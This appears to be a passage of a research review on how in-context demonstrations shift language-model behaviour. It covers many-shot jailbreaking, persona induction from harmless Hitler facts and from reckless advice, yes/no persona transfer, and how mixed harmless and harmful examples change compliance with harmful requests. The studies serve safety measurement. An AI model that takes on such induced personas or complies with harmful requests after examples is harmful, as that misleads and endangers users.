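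Call the average after n demonstrations hₙ, and the average over all possible demonstrations v. As with any sample average, the typical distance between hₙ and v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To a first approximation, this distance has no effect on the expected answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. What remains depends on the square of the distance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This gives

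expected probability after n demonstrations = limiting probability + c/n + smaller terms

The probability approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of −1. The power law's constant, c, depends on how much the demonstrations vary and on how the later layers respond to the average.

Suppose, for example, that the head extracts either +1 or −1 from each demonstration, with equal chance, and that the later layers turn the average of these values, h, into a probability of 0.9 − 0.4h². After n demonstrations, the expected value of h² is 1/n, so the expected probability is 0.9 − 0.4/n. It is 50% after one demonstration, 80% after four and 89% after forty.

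This mechanism is compatible with both task inference and copying. Anil and colleagues designed it as a simplified version of task vectors and function vectors, but they point out that it includes, as a special case, continuing a sequence such as "a a a a" with an induction head. In that case, the previous-token head does the gathering and the induction head does the averaging. The same exponent would therefore fit both a model that summarises a task and one that copies a letter.

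They also identify a second source of the same power law. An attention head always gives some attention to the marker at the start of the text, and that share falls as the prompt gets longer. Suppose the marker attracts as much attention as 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations' share is then n/(n + 100), which is 9% after ten, 50% after 100 and 91% after 1,000. This share forms an S-shaped curve on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, so an S-shape is not a sign of inference either.

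The toy model can't be the whole explanation, because its exponent is −1 at every model size, whereas Anil and colleagues found steeper slopes in larger models. They left it to others to test whether real models work like the toy model.

Arora and colleagues raise a weak objection to the toy model, that real curves level off at both ends while the model's curve levels off only after many demonstrations. The derivation is an approximation for large n, so it doesn't apply to the first few demonstrations. In their own tests, letting the power law level off at both ends lowered its average error only from 0.168 to 0.164.

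### Adding steering to demonstrations

A curve becomes more informative if researchers change something else in the model and predict how the curve will move. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports an experiment of this kind. Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The researchers made the vector by taking the model's average activations for answers that matched a persona and subtracting the average for answers that didn't. Their formula is

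log-odds on the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

m is the strength of the steering, a is how strongly the language model responds to it, and b is the prior log-odds. N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α sets how quickly further demonstrations lose their effect. In this mathematical model, steering shifts the prior, demonstrations add evidence, and the total effect is the sum of the two.

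The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of them. The prompts held up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted the formula to the model's answers at some steering strengths and used it to predict its answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

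Setting the log-odds to zero gives the tipping point, the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the measured ones. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, though the correlation was lower for Qwen, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona.

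These are good predictions, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula often had to fill only a small gap between strengths used to fit it. The test did not include predicting the curve for a new persona. The formula also failed under strong steering, when the model's answers moved towards an even split between "yes" and "no" even after many demonstrations.

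Bayes' rule predicts the additive effect if steering changes the prior, but any two influences that don't interact would also add up, whether or not either of them resembles a belief. The steering result is still better evidence for a persona than the shape of the curve is, because the vector can't have worked just by making "yes" more likely. The matching answer was "no" half the time, so the vector must have carried something about the persona that the later layers combined with each question.

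### Why evidence that fades is a departure from Bayes' rule

For an ideal reasoner with independent demonstrations, α would be zero, because each demonstration would add the same amount to the log-odds. The researchers introduced α to match power laws that others had already observed. They assumed a power law and derived how much the evidence must be discounted to produce it, so this part of the formula describes the data and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

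The discount makes a large difference. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so a shift that would take an ideal reasoner 10 demonstrations takes a model about 100. The hundredth demonstration adds a twentieth as much evidence as the first.

The value of α also changes how much protection a low prior gives. In the earlier example, where the persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each demonstration doubles them, making the persona a thousand times rarer raises the number of demonstrations needed from 10 to 20. If the first demonstration has the same effect but α is 0.5, the number rises from 100 to 400. At that same α, steering that cancels half of the original prior log-odds would lower the number from 100 to 25.

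The model may be right to give each additional demonstration less weight, because a hundred questions about narcissism overlap a good deal. Alternatively, it might be losing track of earlier demonstrations, or averaging them as in the toy model. Making the demonstrations more varied could help test this, because α should fall if the discount comes from overlap.

### Coin flips as a test of ideal updating

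Coin flips avoid the problem of overlap. They are independent, and researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would predict. Falck and colleagues used them to test for the martingale property, which ideal reasoning requires when the order of the data carries no information. A model has this property if its predictions stay the same on average when it invents further data for itself. They should stay the same because invented data contain no new information about the world.

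For example, suppose an ideal reasoner with no initial preference among a coin's possible biases sees two heads in two flips. It gives heads a 75% chance on the next flip. If it generates that flip from its own prediction, it has a 75% chance of getting heads, which raises its estimate to 80%, and a 25% chance of getting tails, which lowers it to 60%. Its estimate therefore still averages 75%.

A model that fails this test is not an exact Bayesian reasoner, but passing doesn't show that a model infers anything. A model could predict the next flip by copying an earlier one at random. After three heads and one tail, it would predict heads with a probability of 75%. If it then added its own prediction to the list, the probability would become 80% after heads or 60% after tails. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these still average 75%. An attention head that copied equally from all the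 earlier flips would therefore pass.

Falck and colleagues tested several models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They showed the models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range for an ideal reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and all those tested on this task except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from the ideal on a task with short written records of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian.

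The failures with long continuations are the least convincing, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each flip would make at least one error in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem and rely mainly on shorter continuations. The bell-curve failures are harder to dismiss, since the models generated only 50 numbers after seeing 100.

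Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test with ordinary multiple-choice questions, asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer each one repeatedly. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized. This suggests that some violations of the martingale property are temporary, although stable averages are not enough to show that the property holds.

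A model can also fail an exact test and still predict nearly as well as an ideal reasoner. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% random guessing into the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, then compared them with the ideal after 256 coin flips. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.020 bits per flip relative to the ideal, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.011. These losses are small, since the outcome of a fair coin flip carries one bit. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to a plain count of past frequencies, especially after few examples. But a plain count gives zero probability to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so this comparison mainly shows that the models allowed for unseen outcomes.

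Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared models' predictions with Bayesian updating. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When told the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning mostly ignored it and gave heads a probability of around 60–80%. Showing them flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not fully correct them.

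The researchers then changed the coin from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through a run of 100 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives every flip equal weight, didn't match the models' predictions well. A modified version, which multiplied the weight of all earlier evidence by a fixed factor at each new flip, came much closer. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

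Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a slight discount. This is a fair description of Mistral, whose predictions reflected roughly the last dozen flips, but not of Gemma. Gemma's discount factor of 0.31 puts about 90% of the weight on the last two flips, which is hard to distinguish from copying the latest outcome. Some discounting was reasonable because the coin did change, but only once in 100 flips. This discounted rule would also pass the martingale test, even though its predictions depend on the order of the flips.

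*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips one at a time. Their estimates generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often became too confident. Heavy reliance on recent flips could also explain this overconfidence, since the last few flips will often contain a run of heads or tails that gets too much weight.

Gupta and colleagues ask whether language models' predictions behave as Bayesian predictions would. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the models are Bayesian.

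### Different mechanisms with similar curves

The following invented example compares four ways demonstrations could bring out a behaviour. In each, the probability reaches 50% after 100 demonstrations. The first two columns of probabilities start from odds of 1 to 1,000 and add evidence, either by the same amount for each demonstration or with an α of 0.5. The third column is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations when the start marker gets as much attention as 100 of them. The last assumes that later layers exaggerate this share by cubing its odds.

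| Demonstrations | Equal evidence | Fading evidence | Share of attention | Exaggerated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3% | 12% | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 95% | 67% | 89% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% | 98% |

An experimenter with good data could rule out the equal-evidence model or the plain share-of-attention model. The fading-evidence model involves a prior and a hypothesis about a persona, while the exaggerated-share model involves only attention. These two are much harder to separate because their predictions never differ by more than about six percentage points.

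The predictions from fading evidence and the exaggerated share differ far more in relative terms when the behaviour is very rare. After a single demonstration, its probability is about 1 in 500 with fading evidence and 1 in a million with the exaggerated share. Detecting this difference by counting harmful replies would take an enormous number of trials, but measuring the model's log-probabilities could reveal it. Even then, a slightly different rule for the later layers might make the two predictions match.

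Most of these studies fit a curve to the average over many prompts. A smooth average doesn't show that evidence accumulates gradually within any one prompt. If a model switched abruptly from refusing to complying, but at a different point in each prompt, the average would still rise smoothly.

A developer can still use a fitted curve to estimate how many demonstrations would bring out a behaviour, or to check whether training has raised that number, without knowing the mechanism. These forecasts are most reliable within the range of prompt lengths the developer has measured. Curves can also refute specific theories, and the evidence from persona questions already counts against the theory that models reason as if every demonstration were independent and equally informative.

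To learn whether a model is inferring or copying, experimenters need to keep the number of demonstrations fixed and change their content or the final question. In most of the persona and jailbreak experiments, every demonstration points towards the same behaviour, so a model that infers a persona and a model that copies recent answers would mostly give the same answers.

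## Whether examples change behaviour they never demonstrate

An experimenter can fill a prompt with examples on one subject and then ask about another. If the model copies the pattern, the examples should change little beyond the format and style of its answer, but if it infers a persona, they should change the content too. This is the best available test for telling copying from inference, at least when the answer changes, because the two usually predict different results. In tests that use wrong labels or learning curves, they often predict the same result.

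### Harmless facts about Hitler

Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions with first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him on its own. They then asked one of five questions about identity, such as the model's name or its mother's name, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whom it would invite to a dinner party. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, so each result comes from 100 answers. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

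The model identified as Hitler about half the time after about six facts, and almost always after 15. The belief-dynamics formula fitted this rise well. The alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, and the researchers also report scores of 20–30 after 32 facts. The name wasn't in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it, and the facts included no ethical or political statements. This is strong evidence that the model combined the facts into a character.

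The size of the fall depends a lot on the questions. Asking what someone would do as ruler of the world easily brings out Hitler's views. On a broader set of 38 questions that also covered daily life, science and AI, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. The persona hardly affected the answers to many of the questions about AI and society. Repeating five questions 20 times also gives little evidence of how the model would answer a sixth.

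The effect appeared in other models but varied in strength. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to 70–80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. The Terminator is a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, and examples about him affected GPT-4.1 more than Llama, the reverse of the Hitler result. When the prompt set the year as 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after one example and 70–79% after more, compared with about 30% for Llama after 32. When the year was 1995, both models gave evil responses only around 2–8% of the time. Prompts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt produced answers that fit a president 40–60% of the time.

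### Lists that produced no persona

Three other sets of examples, listing German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no persona when placed in a prompt, even with 90 examples. The bird names are the hardest of these results to reconcile with the persona account, because the model that Betley and colleagues trained on such names did take on a nineteenth-century outlook.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining text, and that the sets about cities, dishes and birds don't. This is plausible, but they added the condition after seeing which sets failed. It also doesn't fit the training result very well, since that result suggests models can connect old bird names with a nineteenth-century writer.

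The failure is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that every example adds the same amount of evidence. If each bird name were 1.1 times as likely under the old-fashioned persona as under the assistant, 90 independent names would multiply the odds of the persona by more than 5,000. If the evidence instead grew with the square root of the number of examples, the same names would multiply the odds by only about 2.5, and no persona would appear. The persona account can therefore explain the failure only if each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

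Copying explains the bird names result more simply, and so does inferring the narrow task "use old bird names". Neither can explain the Hitler facts result, so the same model may process different examples in different ways.

### Markers that switch the persona on and off

In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant replies, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". They put markers at the start and end of the Hitler facts only. The model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the final question had the same markers, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it had none. As a control, they marked the assistant replies instead. This reversed the result, with the persona appearing on unmarked questions, so the markers themselves don't suggest Hitler.

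A model that drew one conclusion from the whole prompt would have given the same identity with or without markers. This model relied on whichever examples resembled the question in format, as a copying head does. But it could not have got Hitler's name by copying from the marked examples. The results fit two explanations. The model may have selected the relevant examples by matching their format and then inferred who was speaking in them, or it may have inferred from the start that the prompt contained two speakers and that the markers showed which was which.

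### Arguing a fine-tuned model out of its persona

Berczi and colleagues also tried the reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the facts, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the answers recovered only 14%.

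The researchers think that training raises the prior on the persona until examples can no longer shift it, but the arithmetic doesn't clearly support this. Going from 71% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 40, and if each assistant answer halved the odds, five or six more answers would cancel that increase. Either the answers had much less effect than that, or the odds were higher than they looked, since a hundred responses can't distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.9% one.

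In the models with the least training, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler persona more likely. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled their training. This is consistent with inference if the format counts as evidence for the persona only once, while the content of each new answer adds evidence against it. If the models had just copied the assistant answers, the persona should have weakened from the start.

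They fine-tuned another version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when markers were present. On marked questions, putting marked assistant answers in the prompt cut the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while unmarked answers raised it to 72%. They conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs about who is speaking in marked and unmarked text. The fall to 0% supports this, but if the beliefs were separate, unmarked answers should not have affected marked questions. With 100 responses per condition, the rise could also be chance.

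### Adopting the name without the values

A model can claim to be a character and still behave much like the assistant. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the claim and the behaviour separately for characters including Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The identity score measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona, including when asked to step out of character. The value-drift score combines six measures, most of them about refusing harmful requests and giving aligned answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

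| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on marked facts, markers present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The instruction "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| An instruction that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

After 32 examples, the model introduced itself as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused in the assistant's usual words. Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like GPT-4.1 after examples, so its large fall in alignment in the earlier experiment may have been specific to Hitler or to the five questions used there. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. Marie Curie, the harmless comparison, produced almost no value drift in any model, which suggests that adopting a character doesn't by itself make a model more harmful.

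The model may also be role-playing. A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment with 15 facts found that Llama sometimes described the person in the third person, writing that "the individual in question" probably held traditional views on gender roles. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced by examples are "largely role-play". In their view, the model infers that the user wants a character, then infers which one.

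A model that describes an unnamed person's likely views is still inferring, because it has drawn a conclusion about someone from facts on other subjects. It also hasn't copied the first-person format of the examples. Whether the model then acts like that person seems to depend on how it interprets the user's request and how firmly post-training keeps it in the assistant's role.

### Reckless advice on other subjects

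Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used bad advice instead of a life story. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers, either all about investments or all about extreme sports. They then asked it 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. Of its answers, 28.6% were misaligned after the investment examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. For a user who felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off their social support so that they would have to "sink or swim".

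When the researchers presented the same reckless answers as excerpts from documents, the rates were only 1.1% and 1.4%. The persona account predicts this difference, because a document that contains bad advice is weak evidence about the assistant reading it. Copying could also explain it if attention heads match the layout of a conversation. Layout alone was not enough, though, because the investment examples had no effect when they kept their question-and-answer form but were labelled as bad examples or as somebody else's.

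An explicit instruction had a larger effect than the layout. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue the style and attitude of the documents about investments, the share of misaligned answers on their full set of 64 questions rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with sensible documents had no harmful effect. They point out that ordinary instruction-following would predict both results. On this reading, the model treats a series of reckless answers as an implied request for more, and infers the broad task "answer recklessly" without inferring a reckless person. The test can't easily distinguish inferring a task from inferring a person, because a consistent attitude to risk is both a style of answering and a character trait.

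Two further results count against the idea that examples simply add up as evidence for a persona. Gemini's misalignment was strongest with two to eight investment examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. They may have recognised the pattern and declined to follow it, but their unchanged answers are not evidence either way.

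Anil and colleagues found that showing Claude 2.0 examples of compliance with one kind of harmful request generally did little to make it comply with another kind. Examples drawn from many kinds did carry over to a kind missing from the prompt. This makes sense if the model is inferring how the assistant behaves. A hundred answers to requests for discriminatory material fit equally well with an assistant that helps with anything and one that helps only with such requests, but varied examples rule out the narrower explanation.

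Variety also makes it more likely that some example resembles the new request, which would help a model that copies. An experimenter could check this by making the closest example in each prompt equally similar to the new request. The test is also less demanding than the others in this section, because the examples did demonstrate answering harmful requests and only the subject was new.

### A persona carried by yes and no

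*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) makes the most thorough attempt to remove any relevant content from the examples, using a four-step method.

1. Instruct a model to give either good advice or dangerous advice on one subject, such as medicine, and have it answer a question on that subject.
2. Ask it nonsensical questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and record how strongly it leans towards yes or no.
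3. Choose the nonsensical questions on which the good and bad advisers differ most, and give each the answer that one adviser favours more than the other does.
4. Start a new conversation containing only these questions and answers, then test the model on advice.

For the last step, they measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten good and bad advice, and compared this with the results after the same nonsensical questions with random answers. Answers from the bad adviser generally shifted Mistral Small 24B towards bad advice, including on subjects other than the original one. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every subject, and its financial advice hardly changed.

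The good and bad prompts contain the same questions in the same order and differ only in which are answered "Yes" and which "No", so any difference in the model's advice must come from the pattern of answers. Neither prompt contains any advice to copy, and copying "Yes" or "No" would not produce a paragraph of bad advice. A model that searched for an earlier passage resembling a medical question would find the same nonsense in both prompts.

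In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on them comes to prefer cats. Researchers have proposed that training might link particular number tokens with the word "cat". This explanation doesn't apply to Feng and Radmard's method, which involves no training and matches the questions, so that the only words that differ between prompts are "yes" and "no".

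One remaining shallow explanation is that the bad adviser says yes more often, and a long run of yeses in its prompt makes a model more agreeable in general. Random answers don't rule this out, because only about half of them would be yes. Shuffling the adviser's answers among the questions would rule it out, because the number of yeses stays the same.

Another result, which nobody predicted, is hard for either side to explain. When the researchers removed the instruction to give bad advice before asking the nonsensical questions, but left the bad advice in the conversation, Mistral's answers instead made good advice more likely later on. Radmard suggests that the model became defensive in response to the unexplained bad advice, and that its answers then conveyed this defensive persona. That would be a striking case of inference. However, Radmard's summary gives the direction of these effects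 but not their size, and the method deliberately picks the most informative questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can infer a persona from so little material than that it usually does.

### Whether a famous name does the work

A less interesting explanation for the Hitler result is that the model works out the name and then produces the sort of text that usually appears near it. The model would still have to infer the name, since the prompt doesn't contain it. But its changed answers to unrelated questions would come from stored associations with Hitler, not from inferring what sort of person gives answers like those in the prompt.

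Some evidence favours this explanation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical facts about each of 15 historical characters. With all 32 facts, the model adopted the identity 50.4% of the time on average, but 80–100% of the time for the more famous characters and 0% for more obscure ones. In *Personascope*, the instruction "You are Lord Voldemort" alone shifted GPT-4.1's values about twice as much as 32 examples did, so associations with the name could explain the examples' entire effect.

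Fame would also matter if the model were inferring a persona, because a model can hardly identify somebody it has no information about. Five of Sturgeon and colleagues' characters were general types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s or a chronicler in ancient Athens, rather than famous individuals. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate, from the model's activations, how true the model represents a statement to be. After the model was given biographical facts about a character, the classifier's scores fell less for false claims the character would have believed than for false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. With 32 facts, this difference averaged 0.82 for the five types and 0.90 for the ten real people, so it can't have required a famous name.

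The internal shift is small, though, and the model still represented most of the false claims as false. Much of the shift in Llama also didn't depend on the particular character, because facts from the other characters' lives produced a difference of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia-style facts produced one of about 0.33. The model may have inferred little more than that the speaker lived in the past. In Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive difference.

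An experimenter could rule out associations with a famous name by describing an invented person. The facts would match no known person but would tend to go with certain values among people in general. For example, early nights, ironed shirts and a labelled spice rack might suggest somebody cautious with money. A second prompt would give the same number of facts, in the same format, about an invented person likely to be careless with it. If the model could not name either person but its financial advice still differed in the expected direction, associations with a famous name could not explain the difference.

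*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar test with real but unknown people. Interview-style facts about participants in psychology experiments barely helped models predict what each participant did, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. But the models may have had almost nothing to infer from, because many of the facts were basic details such as age, nationality and education, which may be poor predictors of behaviour in an experiment.

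The reckless advice and the yes-or-no answers are better evidence against the famous-name explanation, because neither pointed to a known individual and both changed what models said on other subjects. However, they pointed to a general kind of adviser, which a model might treat as a broad task instead of a person. The Hitler facts point much more clearly to a person, but he is one of the most written-about people in history.

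## What models take from mixed harmless and harmful examples

When every example in a prompt shows an assistant answering a harmful request, the examples demonstrate both that the assistant does what users ask and that it does so even when the request is harmful. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), Sihui Dai and Mann Patel separated the two by adding examples where the assistant answers a harmless request.

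### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel compare three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant complies with any request, so an answered question about cooking counts as much as one about weapons, and replacing one with the other should change nothing. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, harmless examples carry no information because the model already answers harmless requests, so adding them to a fixed number of harmful examples should make no difference. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, but by different amounts. Harmless examples could make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or less willing, which they call dilution.

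Inference could produce any of these results, depending on which task or persona the model infers, but copying could produce fewer of them. A model that copies from the most similar examples should rely mainly on the harmful ones, since they resemble the harmful request. Dilution is harder to explain as copying, because none of the examples contains a refusal to copy.

### How harmless examples changed compliance

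Dai and Patel tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets. They ran each request twice, drawing new random examples each time, so every condition produced 2,808 replies. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones before the harmful ones.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total number of examples, at values from 4 to 128, and varying the harmful share from none to all. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance hardly changed, but the differences were significant at most of the larger totals. They therefore rejected the hypothesis for all four models.

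They repeated this test with harmless examples that kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones, so a request about building a bomb became one about building a PC. The harmful share still mattered in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, so sentence structure can't explain why harmful examples had more effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were no longer significant at any total number of examples. The rejection is therefore not robust for that model, which responds so little to either kind of example that it is hard to tell which kind has an effect.

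To choose between the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones, N_b. They then fitted this formula to about 42,000 replies from each model:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

A β₂ near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive β₂ supports amplification, and a negative β₂ supports dilution. Because the formula uses logarithms, the first harmless example has as much effect as the next two together, or the four after those. Adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none multiplies the odds of compliance by 32 to the power β₂, the value shown in the last column of the table.

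| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, after 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

If Llama or Gemma would otherwise comply half the time, 31 harmless examples would lower that to about a third. OLMo's coefficient was not significantly different from zero, and with this many replies, an effect a quarter the size of Llama's would almost certainly have shown up. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B was statistically significant but tiny, enough to raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%.

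The result for Llama seems to conflict with the finding by Kim, Lee and colleagues that harmless text weakened refusal in Llama models. But most of their prompts also began with an instruction to misbehave, and harmless text may weaken resistance to such an instruction while strengthening refusal when there isn't one.

The measurements also depend on WildGuard, the model that Dai and Patel used to label each reply as compliance or refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal phrases to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. On average, adding a phrase changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal a third of the time. WildGuard may therefore have labeled some replies in Dai and Patel's study as refusals when they opened with an apology but then helped. This could distort the trends only if harmless examples made such replies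 more or less common.

### Before and after preference optimisation

OLMo's developers release versions of the model from successive stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could check when harmless examples stopped affecting harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, which means 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. β₂ was −0.011 after preference optimisation and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, neither significantly different from zero.

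They suggest that supervised fine-tuning left refusal linked to general cooperativeness, so examples of a cooperative assistant also made the model less likely to refuse. Preference optimisation then seems to have separated the two. This reading is plausible, but it rests on one family of models, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the preference training made the difference.

A model that loses this sensitivity to harmless examples isn't necessarily safer in general. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller OLMo 3 7B on harmful requests without any examples and found that preference optimisation raised the share of unsafe answers. On one test set, the share was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of post-training. The two experiments used models of different sizes, so they don't show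 that both changes happen in the same model. A developer would still need to measure both.

### Copying the form without the behaviour

Dai and Patel also tested whether models copy the form of the examples as readily as they adopt the behaviour. Each prompt held 64 examples, usually half of them harmful, and every example answer began with the same phrase, either "Answer:", which is neutral, or "Sure I can help with that!", which signals compliance. They counted how often the model's own reply began with that phrase, separately for compliant replies and refusals.

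Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral phrase and 51.5% with the willing one, so it often wrote that it could help and then declined. Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between the two, and GPT-OSS-20B gave its standard refusal without either phrase.

As the harmful share of the examples rose from a quarter to three-quarters, Llama's compliance rose by 27 points, but it copied the neutral opening phrase 86–92% of the time throughout. If the model were simply continuing the pattern of earlier replies, the two rates should have changed together. An induction head could easily account for the copied phrase, since all 64 examples began with it, but whether Llama went on to help depended on what the examples were about.

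Gemma showed the opposite combination. Its compliance was more than 30 points higher with the examples than without them, yet it began at most 3% of its replies with the neutral phrase. This is hard to explain if Gemma was copying earlier answers verbatim, but it could still have copied something more abstract, such as the decision to help.

Dai and Patel interpret Gemma's refusals as an override, in which the model decides to refuse and then discards whatever format it has picked up. But the willing phrase could itself make refusal less likely. A model that has already written that it can help may be more likely to go on to help, so few refusals would begin with that phrase even without an override. The neutral phrase shouldn't have this effect, but Gemma used it so rarely in any reply that its absence from refusals is weak evidence of an override. Adding the willing phrase to every example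 also lowered Gemma's compliance by 19–23 points, which happened in none of the other models. This suggests that Gemma reacts to the phrase's meaning or to its oddity.

### Why the latest examples count most

The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples, Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful ones came last, less when the two kinds were mixed, and least when the harmful ones came first or sat between two blocks of harmless ones. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B it was only one or two points.

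An ideal reasoner who treats the examples as exchangeable, as the martingale test also assumes, would ignore their order. But a conversation can change direction, and its latest turns then better predict what comes next, so a sensible reasoner might give them more weight.

Other experiments have found this kind of discounting in simpler settings. Gupta and colleagues found that, for the coin whose bias changed halfway, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B multiplied the weight of earlier flips by about 0.47 at each new flip, compared with 0.88 for the version without instruction tuning. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on die rolls and on numbers from a bell curve, with the source of the data again changing halfway. Every model discounted older evidence, and the instruction-tuned versions did so more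 strongly.

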